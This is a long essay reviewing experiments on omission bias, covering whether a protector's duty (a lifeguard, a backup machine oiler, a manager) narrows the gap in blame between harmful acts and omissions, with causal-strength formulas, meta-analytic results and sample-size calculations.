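Two groups may differ even when a study finds no significant difference between them. Suppose 40 people rate a harmful act, another 40 rate the matching omission, and the average ratings are identical. The margin of error would still allow a true difference (*d*) of up to about 0.44 in either direction. That is almost as large as the gap Jamison and colleagues found in the tennis story, so a study of that size could miss an ordinary omission bias.

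A defender can reply by comparing the stories. If the gap in blame between acts and omissions is large when the rules differ and much smaller when they match, then the rules explain much of it, even if a little remains. This supports the claim that unequal rules inflate omission bias, which is enough to cast doubt on many earlier experiments. But even a small remaining gap would contradict the stronger claim that people have no basic tendency to judge acts more severely.

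A simple rule made up for an experiment may also not resemble a lifeguard's duty. Participants told about a rule may judge whether it was obeyed and pay little attention to the harm. *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect* (Güver and Kneer, 2022) reports two preregistered experiments, with 593 participants in total, in which even irrelevant or plainly silly rules changed judgments of who caused an outcome. This suggests that people are sensitive to rules as such, so equal ratings for two breaches of an artificial rule may be weak evidence of how people judge a protector who lets someone die.

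The reply is that the design is simple on purpose, to exclude the affection, rank, training and pay that come with real duties. Any of these might affect blame, as friendship and seniority may have done in Haidt and Baron's stories. If a bare rule is enough to close the gap in blame, a duty on which someone's life depends should be at least as effective. Such a duty plausibly does increase blame for the omission, but the act it is compared with is also more serious. Few people care much about a rule against touching a switch, whereas the ban on killing is about as strict as a rule can be, and a duty to rescue would have to be equally strict to close the gap.

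This view risks becoming impossible to refute. If people blame a lifeguard more for drowning a swimmer than for watching her drown, a defender can say that the rule against killing was stricter. A defender can say the same about Baron and Miller's Indian students, many of whom recognised a duty but still judged the act worse. To avoid this circularity, researchers need to measure how strict people think each rule is without asking about blame or punishment. They could ask, for example, how much danger a lifeguard must accept to save a swimmer, and how much danger to herself would excuse her for drowning one. If people gave similar answers to both questions and still blamed the killing more, that would be evidence against the equal-duty view.

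## How duty raises blame: through judged causation or directly

People who disagree about whether a duty closes the act-omission gap can still agree that it raises blame for the omission. It could do so in two ways. On the *causal route*, the duty may change what people think caused the death. If a swimmer drowns while a lifeguard stays in her chair and a stranger stays on his towel, people may see the lifeguard's inaction as a cause and the stranger's as background. On the *direct route*, people may see both failures as equally causal and blame the lifeguard more simply because rescuing swimmers was her job.

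How duty raises blame affects how far the gap in blame between acts and omissions can shrink. Holding someone's head under water is about as clear a cause of death as there could be. If duty works only through judged causation, it can make the lifeguard's omission seem as much a cause as that act but not usually more, so the gap could close but would rarely reverse. If duty raises blame directly, this limit doesn't apply, and the omission could be blamed more than the act.

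### Who killed the plant?

Suppose Sam goes away for the weekend and her friend Mary agrees to water her plant. Mary doesn't, and the plant dies. Sam will say that Mary's failure to water the plant caused its death. The plant would also have lived if George Bush had watered it, but nobody says that his failure to water it caused its death. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) uses this example to introduce the *selection problem*, which is to explain why people pick out one of the many conditions behind an outcome and call it a cause. The problem is worse for omissions, because if an omission is a cause whenever the opposite act would have prevented the outcome, then almost everyone alive caused the plant's death.

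Some philosophers avoid this by holding that a cause must be physically connected to its effect, so omissions cause nothing. On that view Bush did not cause the plant's death, but neither did Mary. In 2005 McGrath proposed a narrower rule, that an omission causes an outcome only if the missing act would have been a "normal would-be preventer" of it. Mary's watering the plant would have been a normal way to prevent its death, because she was supposed to water it, while Bush's watering it would not have been.

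"Normal" here covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. The two can conflict, as when a lifeguard sleeps through every shift. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a study suggesting that what ought to happen has more influence. Participants read about an office where administrative assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, while professors are not allowed to but always do. One of each takes a pen, and the receptionist runs out. Participants tended to say that the professor had caused the problem and the assistant had not. If people judge omissions in the same way, they will still see a lifeguard's failure to act as a cause when she habitually sleeps on duty.

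On McGrath's account, we can't tell whether the lifeguard caused the death until we know what she was supposed to do. Henne and colleagues tested whether ordinary people judge causes this way. In their first experiment, 58 Americans read about an invented ball game in which Zach doesn't warn his teammate Harmon about an opponent, who then knocks Harmon out of the game. When the rules allowed Zach to speak, 72% agreed that his silence had caused this, compared with 24% when the rules forbade it. But the experiment varied whether Zach was allowed to speak, not whether he had a duty to, and fewer people may have agreed in the second case only because they excused him for obeying the rules.

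The second experiment is closer to the lifeguard's case. Janet's job is to oil a machine. Neither she nor her colleague Kate oils it, and it breaks down. When nobody expected Kate to oil the machine, 21% of participants agreed that her not doing so caused the breakdown, compared with 92% when she was Janet's backup. Kate does the same thing in both versions, and she could have prevented the breakdown in both by oiling the machine. Nearly everyone also called Janet's omission a cause in both versions. People evidently do not think that one protector's failure makes another's causally irrelevant.

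Participants might have said "caused" only because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to hold Kate responsible. To reduce this risk, Henne and colleagues ran a memory test. A longer version of the story said that Kate's inaction "allowed" the machine to break down, and 136 participants later had to fill in that verb from memory. When Kate was the backup, 71% wrongly remembered a form of "cause", compared with 48% when she was not. The duty seems to have affected how people understood the story.

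Another worry, from the philosopher Helen Beebee, is that omissions explain outcomes without causing them and that people confuse the two. If so, more reflective people should call omissions causes less often. Henne and colleagues found no sign of this among 148 economics students who took a short test of reflective thinking. Ratings were also similar whether students were asked if Kate's omission had caused the breakdown or if the machine had broken down because she hadn't oiled it. That similarity is weak evidence against Beebee, since "because" can also suggest a cause.

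These experiments support the first half of the causal route, that a broken duty makes an omission look more like a cause, even when the omission harms only a machine. But Henne and colleagues did not measure blame, so their results don't show whether people would blame Kate more because they see her as a cause.

### A formula for causal strength

Icard and colleagues offer a formula for how much of a cause something seems to be. They start from the idea that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, and that they imagine normal events more readily than abnormal ones. When people imagine that a supposed cause did not happen, they check whether it was *necessary*, that is, whether the outcome would have been avoided. When they imagine that it did happen but let other circumstances vary, they check whether it was *sufficient*, that is, whether the outcome would still have followed. For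 an omission, the formula is:

causal strength = P(rescue) × necessity + P(omission) × sufficiency

P(rescue) is how often people imagine the person making the rescue, and P(omission) is how often they imagine the person not making it, so the two add up to 1. Both partly reflect what the person ought to do, so they are not forecasts of what the person will do.

Suppose a lifeguard and a stranger both watch a swimmer drown, and either could have saved her alone. Suppose also that people imagine the lifeguard making the rescue 90% of the time and the stranger 10% of the time. Each omission has a necessity of 1, because the swimmer would have lived if that person had gone in, even if the other had still done nothing. The sufficiency of each omission is how often people imagine the other person failing too. The lifeguard's omission has a sufficiency of 0.9, because people usually imagine the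 stranger doing nothing, and the stranger's has a sufficiency of 0.1, because they rarely imagine the lifeguard doing nothing.

- Lifeguard: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99
- Stranger: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

People rate the stranger low partly because they rarely imagine him going into the water, and partly because they expect the lifeguard to go in if he does not.

A killer who holds the swimmer under water scores 1 for causal strength, assuming that this act was necessary and sufficient for her death. The causal gap between act and omission is therefore 0.81 for the stranger but only 0.01 for the lifeguard. If blame followed causal strength alone, the lifeguard's duty would almost close the gap in blame between her and the killer.

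We can apply the same invented probabilities to the machine, with 0.9 for whoever has the job of oiling it and 0.1 for Kate when the job is not hers.

| Whose omission | Causal strength | Participants who called it a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Janet, when Kate has no duty | 0.99 | 96% |
| Kate, when she has no duty | 0.19 | 21% |
| Janet, when Kate is her backup | 0.91 | 95% |
| Kate, when she is the backup | 0.91 | 92% |

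The close match is partly luck, since a percentage of people is not a degree of causal strength and other probabilities would give other scores. But the formula reproduces the pattern, since Kate's duty makes a large difference to her own score and very little to Janet's.

The formula also gives two strangers who could each have saved the swimmer the same score as two lifeguards. Each stranger scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, and each lifeguard scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. People rarely imagine either stranger helping, so each stranger's omission seems sufficient for the death. They readily imagine a lifeguard helping and preventing the death, so each lifeguard's omission seems necessary for it. Most people would presumably blame the lifeguards more. If they do, either the formula misdescribes how people judge causes here or duty also raises blame directly.

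The formula implies that a person's duty matters more when the other person present also has one. With the same numbers, a duty raises someone's score from 0.19 to 0.91 if the other person is a lifeguard, but only from 0.91 to 0.99 if the other is a stranger. In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) found robust support for this kind of interaction, testing moral norms with 1,000 participants and norms about how things should function with 3,000.

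### When either failure would have been enough

Now suppose the rescue takes two people, one to swim out and one to hold the rope. Either person's failure is then sufficient for the swimmer to drown. The lifeguard's omission is no longer necessary, because she could not have succeeded while the stranger stayed on his towel. Her score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the stranger's is 0.9, so the formula now makes her less of a cause than him, even though only she broke a duty.

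Icard and colleagues found the same pattern for actions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a man named Billy had caused an outcome. In one story, Billy and Suzy walk into a room and set off a motion detector. Across four such stories, breaking a rule raised Billy's average rating from 3.37 to 5.61 when the outcome needed both people's actions, but lowered it from 4.18 to 3.25 when either person's action was enough. A second experiment found the same reversal for events that were merely unlikely, such as a high dice roll.

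Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019), in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, extended this work to the *action effect*, people's tendency to see actions as more causal than inactions. One explanation is that actions transfer force to their effects and inactions do not. Henne and colleagues suggest instead that people find it easier to imagine someone not taking an action they took than taking one they didn't. In one of their stories, Ned's motorboat starts only if the motor is in the lock position. Either he puts it there, or he finds it there and leaves it alone.

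Across three such stories, participants rated the actions as more causal than the inactions, with averages of 6.25 and 5.75 out of 7. Another group read versions in which something else would have produced the same outcome, and they rated the inactions higher, at 4.11 compared with 2.72 for the actions. A further experiment with 1,695 people and new stories replicated both results. Force cannot explain the reversal, because leaving a switch alone transfers no more force when a second cause is present.

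The stories contain no harm and no duties. Henne and colleagues expect that moral judgments could reverse in the same circumstances, but they did not test this. Such a reversal would be an unusual way for an omission to become worse than an act, because it depends on a backup cause and would happen without any role duty. It is also still unclear exactly what people imagine. In a follow-up study, Henne and colleagues asked participants how relevant the alternatives seemed, and the participants' answers did not explain the action effect.

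Newer experiments test how people judge causation when someone stops a rescuer. In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues told 626 people about Mike, who knocks a bottle off balance in a bar, and Jack, who is about to catch it when Peter pushes him. Participants rated Mike and Peter as causes on a scale from 0 to 1. When Jack was a skilled juggler within easy reach of the bottle, the average rating was 0.60 for Peter and 0.69 for Mike. When Jack was slow and could barely reach it, the averages were 0.53 for Peter and 0.80 for Mike. Participants therefore rated the two men more equally when Jack was more likely to save the bottle.

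This fits McGrath's idea of a normal preventer and suggests that people will see someone who holds back a lifeguard as more of a cause than someone who holds back a weak swimmer. But Jack was a normal preventer because of his skill, not any duty, and the effect varied a good deal across five further stories. A rival formula also fitted the bottle story somewhat better than Icard and colleagues' formula did. The general claim that people judge causes by imagining alternatives is therefore better supported than any exact score.

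### From causing harm to being blamed for it

The causal route also requires that people blame an omission more when they see it as more of a cause. The best evidence comes from Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*. They investigated whether people judge acts more harshly than omissions because of a specifically moral rule or because they see acts as more causal in general.

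In one pair of stories, Ed is driving five dying people to hospital with a cord hanging from his car. He doesn't slow down, and the cord knocks a climber off a cliff. Jack, in the same position, drives past a climber who is already slipping and could have grabbed the cord if Jack had slowed down. In the harmless versions, a rock replaces the climber and the driver is hurrying to the theatre. Twenty participants read the harmful stories and another 20 read the harmless ones.

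Participants who read the harmless stories saw no moral difference between acts and omissions, but still judged that the acts played a much larger causal role. On a scale from 1 (a very large role) to 7 (no role), acts averaged 1.80 and omissions 3.79. People can think that Ed did more than Jack to make a rock fall without disapproving of Ed, so moral disapproval cannot be the only reason people see acts as more causal.

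Cushman and Young then removed causation from some versions of their stories in an online experiment with 500 people. In one story, a burglar either knocks over a barrel or lets it fall, so that it hits a bystander. In other versions, the harm is accidental, or the plan fails and nobody is hurt. The averages below are wrongness ratings across four such stories, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version | Act | Omission |
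|---|---|---|
| Intended harm occurs | 5.68 | 5.51 |
| Harm occurs by accident | 2.73 | 2.41 |
| Intended harm does not occur | 4.86 | 5.15 |

When no harm occurred, the omission no longer seemed less wrong than the action. The causal route predicts this, although the differences are small in every row and only 0.17 points in the first.

A third experiment used the harmful stories again. The difference between acts and omissions averaged 1.34 points when participants judged how much punishment someone deserved, but 0.97 points when they judged how wrong the behaviour was. Earlier research had found that people give more weight to causation when they judge punishment, so this result also fits the causal route. But Cushman and Young point out that participants may have been following American law, which punishes harmful acts more often than harmful omissions.

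These experiments compare acts with omissions and do not vary anyone's duty. Combined with the experiments on Kate and Janet, they make the causal route plausible, because duty makes an omission look more causal and conduct that looks more causal is judged more harshly. But the evidence for these two steps comes from different stories and different participants, and Cushman and Young measured wrongness and punishment, not blame.

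### Blaming someone because it was their job

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe a way for duty to affect blame without making the omission look more causal. Their *path model* sets out the questions people answer on the way to blaming someone:

1. Did something happen that broke a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it? If not, there is nobody to blame.
3. Did that person bring it about intentionally?
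4. If so, what were the person's reasons? Good reasons reduce blame, and bad ones increase it.
5. If not, should the person have prevented it, and could the person have done so? Malle and colleagues call these *obligation* and *capacity*, and blame for unintentional harm requires both.

A lifeguard watching a volleyball game fails to notice a drowning swimmer. She did not intend the death, so people ask whether she should have prevented it. Keeping watch was her job, so they blame her if she could have reached the swimmer in time. A stranger distracted by the same game gets little blame because he had no such duty. A lifeguard who could not have reached the swimmer in time also has an excuse, but hers is that she was unable to help.

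Malle and colleagues expect people to consider obligation before capacity because judging obligation usually takes less information. People can tell from a lifeguard's uniform that she should have acted, but to decide whether she could have, they need to know what she saw, how well she swims and what equipment she had. When the role is familiar, they may not have to think about obligation at all. Anyone who hears that a man forgot his wife's birthday knows he was supposed to remember it.

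Good evidence supports parts of this sequence. In a study by Guglielmo and Malle, participants who could ask for information about a bad event asked mostly about its cause. Once they knew that someone had caused it, they asked mostly whether it was intentional, and after that their questions depended on the answer. In another study, by Monroe and Malle, participants read sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident. They were slower to revise their blame when they learned Eric's reasons for doing it than when they learned whether he could have prevented it, presumably because the reasons made them reconsider whether it was an accident.

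However, there is little direct evidence that obligation raises blame. Malle and colleagues call the evidence "sparse" because most studies use stories in which the person clearly had an obligation, so these studies can't show how people assign blame when there is none. They cite Hamilton's work on hierarchy, but rank brings power and status as well as duties, so that work doesn't isolate the effect of obligation.

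The path model is also less direct than it first appears. In this model, people ask about obligation only after deciding that someone caused the event, and nobody at the beach did anything to the swimmer. Malle and colleagues think even a modest causal contribution is enough for people to move on to the next question. Perhaps people judge that both the lifeguard and the stranger contributed to the death, and distinguish between them only when they ask about obligation. But as McGrath's account implies, people may need to know whose job it was to save the swimmer before they can decide who caused the death. Duty would then affect judgments of both causation and obligation.

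A second difficulty concerns deliberate omissions. A lifeguard who maliciously lets a swimmer drown acts intentionally, so under the model people never reach the question about obligation. Her duty must affect blame in some other way. It may make staying in her chair a breach of a norm in its own right, or it may weaken her reasons. Not wanting to go into cold water is a poor excuse for a stranger and a worse one for a lifeguard. Malle and colleagues say that a person's role affects which reasons count as good ones, but their model does not specify how much.

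This limits what the model can explain about omission bias, which, strictly defined, requires the same intention behind the act and the omission. The model's obligation step applies more naturally to carelessness. Everyone is obliged not to run over a swimmer with a jet ski, but only some people are obliged to notice that she is drowning. The model therefore simply explains why a stranger might be blamed much less for a careless omission than for a careless act, while a lifeguard might be blamed similarly for both.

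### The manager who did not decide

Willemsen and colleagues designed their experiment with the manager and the technician to test whether causation fully explains differences in blame. In earlier studies, the boss had always made the decision, so participants might have blamed the boss more only because they saw the boss as more of a cause. If that were the whole explanation, the technician should have received at least as much blame as the manager when the technician made the decision.

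Participants still blamed the manager more than the technician, although they rated the two men as similar causes of the harm. When the new spare part lowered emissions instead of raising them, participants again rated the men as similar causes but tended to praise the technician more. Something about the manager's role affected moral judgments without a matching difference in causal ratings. Willemsen and colleagues suggest that people expect a manager to care about the community, so he gets little credit for helping and more blame for harming.

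That is some of the best evidence for the direct route, but it concerns a joint decision to act, not a failure to rescue anyone. The manager also has more power and a higher rank than the technician, and Willemsen and colleagues say their experiment cannot separate these features from what people expect of a manager.

Giving the decision to the technician raised his causal rating but did not lower the manager's. Willemsen and colleagues suspect that participants thought the manager could have stepped in and stopped it. If so, participants may have treated his failure to intervene as a cause, much as they did with Kate's failure to oil the machine. The manager's role would then have raised his causal rating to the technician's level and his blame even further, so duty may have raised blame both directly and through judged causation.

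### Whether blame comes first

It is also possible that people blame the lifeguard first and only then decide that she caused the death. In a study by Mark Alicke, which Cushman and Young describe, participants judged a driver who crashes on a slippery road while hurrying home. They rated him as more of a cause of the crash if he wanted to hide cocaine than if he wanted to hide an anniversary present, although his reason for hurrying did not affect the road. People might likewise call Kate's omission a cause because they already disapprove of her neglecting her job.

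This makes ordinary statistics a poor guide to whether causal judgments explain blame. In the harmful versions of the manager story, causal ratings and blame were strongly correlated (0.61 for the manager and 0.73 for the technician, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This could be because causation increases blame, because blame increases causal ratings, or because people's view of the role affects both. For this reason, Cushman and Young changed the stories instead of using the standard statistical test of whether causal judgments explain moral ones. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the path model, Spellman argues that people may revise their judgments of cause and blame in light of each other.

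When either of two people was enough to produce an outcome, participants saw the rule-breaker as less of a cause. Icard and colleagues point out that this is hard to explain if people first condemn someone and then exaggerate that person's causal role. They allow that blame may still affect causal judgments in other ways. In one story with a good outcome, breaking a rule raised Billy's causal rating by less than it did in the other stories, perhaps because participants were reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit.

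Testing a rescue that needs two people would help to separate the routes. Suppose the lifeguard and the stranger both fail to act, and either failure alone is enough for the swimmer to drown. Under the formula, the lifeguard is then less of a cause than the stranger, so on the causal route she should get less blame. If participants called her less of a cause but blamed her more, her duty would have to raise blame in some other way.

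Researchers could also test a case in which no one dies. Suppose the lifeguard and the stranger both watch a swimmer struggle and do nothing, but a wave happens to carry her to safety, so neither can have caused a drowning. If participants still blamed the lifeguard more, the natural explanation would be that duty raises blame directly, although they might think the lifeguard had prolonged the swimmer's ordeal. If the difference largely disappeared, the causal route would seem much more likely.

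To find out how much blame affects causal ratings, researchers could keep the duty fixed and change only the motive. A lifeguard might stay in her chair to finish hiding stolen wallets or writing a birthday card. If participants rated the thief's omission as more of a cause of the drowning than the card writer's, blame might also explain some of duty's effect on causal ratings. Researchers could also test objects instead of people. Participants could judge whether a fire destroyed a room because its sprinkler failed or because nobody had left a garden hose running there. Hardly anyone blames a sprinkler, so if participants still chose the failure of the device meant to prevent the fire, their choice would not depend on blaming it first.

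## Whether the gap narrows, closes or reverses in the data

Haidt and Baron found a smaller gap between acts and omissions in responsible roles, and Willemsen and Reuter found no gap once the rules matched. A *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of many studies, could show which finding is more typical. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. It provides good evidence that omission bias exists but weak evidence about how a duty affects it.

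Across all the studies, the average difference was *g* = 0.45 (*g* is *d* corrected for small samples), about the same as in the replication by Jamison and colleagues. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be anything from barely noticeable to large. The difference was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions about what to do. Journals may prefer studies that find a difference, which would inflate the average. Some tests found signs of this publication bias and others did not, but a difference remained after most corrections for it.

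The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain, and responsibility for the victim might account for some of the variation. In their 2020 poster, Yeung and colleagues tested this in three ways. In a two-level model, responsibility made no significant difference. In a three-level model, which allows for similarities between results from the same article, the gap was larger when the agent had no clear responsibility. They also used MetaForest, a method that builds many decision trees to find which features of a study best predict its result. Responsibility was the second-best predictor, after whether the design was within-subject or between-subject.

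The published paper reports some indication that role responsibility matters, but only after compensating for low statistical power, and it calls the results for such factors inconclusive. The meta-analysis also compares studies whose scenarios differ in much besides duty, such as a story about a parent and a vaccine and one about a tennis player. Thirteen articles are too few to separate the effect of duty from these other differences, even with a better model. The overall average has also changed. In 2020, Yeung and colleagues put it at 0.80 or 0.74, depending on the model, using the same number of samples and articles as the published paper. The change presumably comes from how they coded or combined the results.

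### How a study can create or hide a narrower gap

Spranca and colleagues used a within-subject design because it makes plain that the character has the same intention in both versions. But a participant who sees a lifeguard's act and omission side by side may feel that consistency requires equal ratings, or may guess that the researchers are interested in the difference and exaggerate it. In the 2020 poster, the gap was larger in within-subject studies, although this difference was significant only in the two-level model. The gap may therefore look narrower in a between-subject study of protectors than in a within-subject study of strangers simply because the designs differ.

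In a between-subject design, participants may suspect that a lifeguard who stays in her chair wants the swimmer dead. The gap would then narrow because they imagine malice, not because they hold her to a stricter duty.

One way to equalize intentions is to make the character ready to do the harm herself. Spranca and colleagues did this in their follow-up to the tennis story and in a revised eyewitness story, where Ellen is about to lie when she hears the police reach the wrong conclusion on their own. Of the 35 participants who saw equal intentions in at least one story, 12 still judged the act worse in at least one, and none judged the omission worse. A similar story could have a lifeguard about to push a swimmer off a pier when he slips and falls in, and she leaves him there.

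When ratings cluster near the top of a scale, both the gap and the spread of the ratings shrink. Suppose the gap falls from 14 points for strangers to 7 for protectors, while the standard deviation falls from 30 to 15. The gap has halved in points, but *d* is 0.47 for both groups.

Even when responses have no upper limit, whether the gap narrows can depend on the scale used to analyse them. Jamison and colleagues let participants name any sum in compensation, then analysed the logarithms of the sums so that a few very large awards would not dominate the averages. Suppose participants award $1,000 for a stranger's act and $500 for his omission, but $10,000 for a protector's act and $8,000 for a protector's omission. In dollars, the gap is wider for the protector, at $2,000 instead of $500. On a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios, it is narrower, because the award for the protector's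 act is 1.25 times the award for the omission, while the stranger's is twice as large. Researchers need to decide which of these they mean by "narrowing" before they see the data. A reversal is easier to interpret, since an omission that draws a higher rating than the act on one scale usually does so on the other.

### How many people it takes

Testing whether a duty changes the gap takes many more people than testing whether there is a gap. Suppose each participant reads one of four stories, in which a stranger or a protector either acts or fails to act. The narrowing is the stranger's gap minus the protector's gap, so it combines the random error in four averages. With *n* people in each cell and ratings measured in standard deviations, its standard error is 2/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a two-sided 5% test, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors.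 That gives:

*n* = (2 × 2.8 / narrowing)²

If the stranger's gap is 0.45 and duty removes it, the gap narrows by 0.45 and *n* is about 155. If duty halves the gap, it narrows by 0.225 and *n* is about 620. The table also lists the numbers for related claims.

| Claim to test | Cells | People per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a gap of 0.45 | 2 | 78 | 156 |
| Duty removes a gap of 0.45 | 4 | 155 | 620 |
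| Duty halves a gap of 0.45 | 4 | 620 | 2,480 |
| The protector's gap is smaller than 0.2 in either direction | 2 | 430 | 860 |
| The protector's omission is worse by 0.2 | 2 | 390 | 780 |

These calculations assume that the stranger's gap is 0.45. Detecting its complete removal would take 53 people per cell if the gap were at the upper end of the meta-analysis's confidence interval, and about 1,600 if it were at the lower end. Within-subject designs need fewer people. If each participant judges both the act and the omission, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, 78 people judging the stranger and 78 judging the protector would be enough to detect that duty removes a gap of 0.45.

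Small studies can also exaggerate how much duty narrows the gap. The replication by Jamison and colleagues had 313 participants, a respectable number for this field. A study that divided that many people among four cells would have about a 51% chance of detecting the effect if duty removes the gap and a 17% chance if duty halves it. The result would be significant only if the estimated narrowing were at least 0.44, which is almost the whole gap. So if duty halves the gap, a study of this size will either find nothing significant or report that the gap has nearly disappeared. If journals then publish mainly the significant results, readers will conclude that duty closes the gap.

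A non-significant gap does not show that a protector's gap has closed. To show that, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They decide in advance how large a gap would still be too small to matter, say 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, and then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Even if the true gap is zero, this takes about 430 people per cell for an 80% chance of success, and a margin of 0.1 would take four times as many. The researchers would also need to find a gap for strangers in the same story. Otherwise, the story may be one in which people don't distinguish between acts and omissions for anyone.

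By these standards, narrowing is the best supported of the three outcomes, because Haidt and Baron's experiments and two of the three analyses in the poster suggest it. Willemsen and Reuter's result is a reason to take seriously the possibility that the gap closes, but how informative a finding of no difference is depends on its margin of error.

### When inaction seems worse

Without a special duty, hardly anyone judges an omission worse than the act. Spranca and colleagues found this with the tennis player and the eyewitness, and again with Sam, a mechanic alone in a railway switching station when a train starts to roll. Of 32 participants, 21 thought it worse for Sam to switch the train from a track with two workers to a track with three than to leave it heading for three, and none thought leaving it was worse. Sam was there to check the machinery, so directing trains was presumably not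 his job.

The clearest reversal comes from research on regret. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (2002), Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues told Dutch students about two football coaches whose teams both lost 3–0. One coach had fielded three new players, and the other had kept his team unchanged. When the students knew nothing about earlier matches, 41 of 55 thought the coach who made changes would feel more regret. When both teams had also lost their previous match 4–0, 37 of 55 chose the coach who kept his team unchanged. Zeelenberg and colleagues call this the *inaction effect* and argue that a defeat calls for a change, so doing nothing becomes the abnormal choice.

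A second experiment, with 75 students, also asked how responsible each coach was for the defeat, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Previous match | Coach who changed the team | Coach who did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Not mentioned | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Lost | 3.2 | 5.2 |

In a third experiment, the previous defeat mattered less when it was uninformative. After a defeat by another amateur team, 42 of 50 students held the passive coach more responsible. After a defeat by a professional team, which is weak evidence about whether an amateur side needs changing, 28 of 50 did.

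These results show that the usual preference for inaction can flip when the situation calls for action, as when a lifeguard sees a swimmer drowning. They do not yet show that people blame a protector more for an omission than for an action. Both coaches have the same job in every version, so the experiments vary the need for action but not the coach's duty. Neither coach intends harm. "Responsible" may mean having caused the defeat or deserving blame for it. Steenland changed his team and lost by the same score, so it is doubtful that a change would have prevented Straathof's defeat. If it would not have, his inaction was not an omission in the sense of failing to prevent harm.

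Regret is a particularly poor proxy for blame. In the replication by Jamison and colleagues, participants thought that the tennis player and the eyewitness would regret their silence slightly more than their acts (*d* of about 0.2 and 0.26), yet judged the acts more immoral. Participants who thought a character would feel more regret also tended to judge the character's conduct less immoral. People might therefore judge a passive coach less harshly because of his greater regret.

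### What protectors choose for themselves

A preference for inaction may affect a lifeguard's decision about whether to act without affecting how others judge her afterwards, or the reverse. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, a laboratory experiment on passive and active generosity, found no difference between acts and omissions in what people chose to do, but left open whether observers would judge the choices differently.

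Most of the research on protectors' own decisions concerns parents and vaccines. In the best-known study, *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron found that people imagining a child at risk from flu were reluctant to vaccinate. They were even more reluctant when some children belonged to a group at risk of dying, although the overall probability of death was the same and no test could identify those children. The reluctance fell sharply when participants learned that the children the vaccine would kill would otherwise have died of flu. In *Reference points and omission bias* (1994), Baron and Ritov suggest that, without this information, people treat deaths from the vaccine and deaths from the disease as separate kinds of outcome. If they also give losses more weight than gains, the deaths a vaccine causes will count for more than the deaths it prevents.

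Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, doubted that people generally prefer inaction. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the risks of the vaccine and the disease were balanced. A clear majority in both groups said yes, whereas people who preferred inaction should mostly have said no. They argue that the measures in earlier studies could have made a majority seem opposed to vaccination when it was not. In their data, choices depended more on which bad outcome people expected to regret, and this led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Few participants mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices.

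Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, took up this challenge and also other researchers' suggestion that what looks like omission bias is sometimes a preference for whatever is normal. That would matter for protectors. Going into the water is normal for a lifeguard, so the preference would push her towards a rescue, even though it would keep most people on the beach out of the water.

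Real decisions are harder to interpret because people also disagree about the risks. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues mailed 200 surveys to readers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, 43 were non-vaccinators, and they were more likely than the others to think that vaccinating was the more dangerous choice. Someone who believes that could refuse the vaccine without any bias towards inaction. Baron and Ritov, however, cite research by Asch and colleagues in which omission bias was correlated with mothers' resistance to the combined vaccine that includes whooping cough, though this cannot show which came first.

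Only one of these studies compares different roles directly. In the fourth experiment by Spranca and colleagues, 48 people imagined being a physician treating a patient, a patient deciding for themselves, and a public health official deciding for many patients. An infection could cause permanent brain damage, and so could the treatment. In some cases the risk was 20% without treatment and 15% with it, and in others the figures were the other way round. Participants rated each option from −100 to 100 as a decision, and could go beyond those limits if they wished. These were the average ratings for the option with the 20% risk:

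| Imagined role | Doing nothing | Treating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | −38.0 | −51.5 | 13.5 |
| Patient | −34.9 | −51.9 | 17.0 |
| Official | −38.4 | −68.1 | 29.7 |

Ratings of inaction were similar for the patient, the physician and the official. If a duty to others made inaction seem worse, the ratings should have been much lower for the physician and the official than for the patient. The gap between harmful treatment and inaction was largest for the official because harmful treatment seemed worst in that role. When Spranca and colleagues averaged over both levels of risk, the gaps were 11 points for the physician, 14 for the patient and 23 for the official, and did not differ significantly.

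That is weak evidence that the roles are alike. The published test for the patient's gap implies a margin of error of about 15 points either way, more than the difference between the physician and the official. The overall preference for inaction was also mild, since when treatment was the safer option, participants preferred to do nothing in only 19 of 144 comparisons. One explanation for this preference was that treatment carried slightly less risk, "but the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". Some protectors may therefore hold back because they expect others to blame them more for a harmful act than for a harmful omission. They would have less reason to hold back in a role where people blame both equally.

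## What gives someone a duty to protect

The protectors in the experiments so far have been friends, bosses, physicians and people imagining themselves as parents. Each of these roles combines several features that might create a duty to protect. A mother is related to her child, usually chose to raise it and has authority over it. The child depends on her for food, and she may be the only adult in the house. In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) point out that people will probably blame a mother severely for not feeding her child when she easily could, but will not normally blame a restaurant owner for not feeding a hungry customer who isn't paying. The two differ in nearly all of these features, so the comparison can't show which feature creates the duty.

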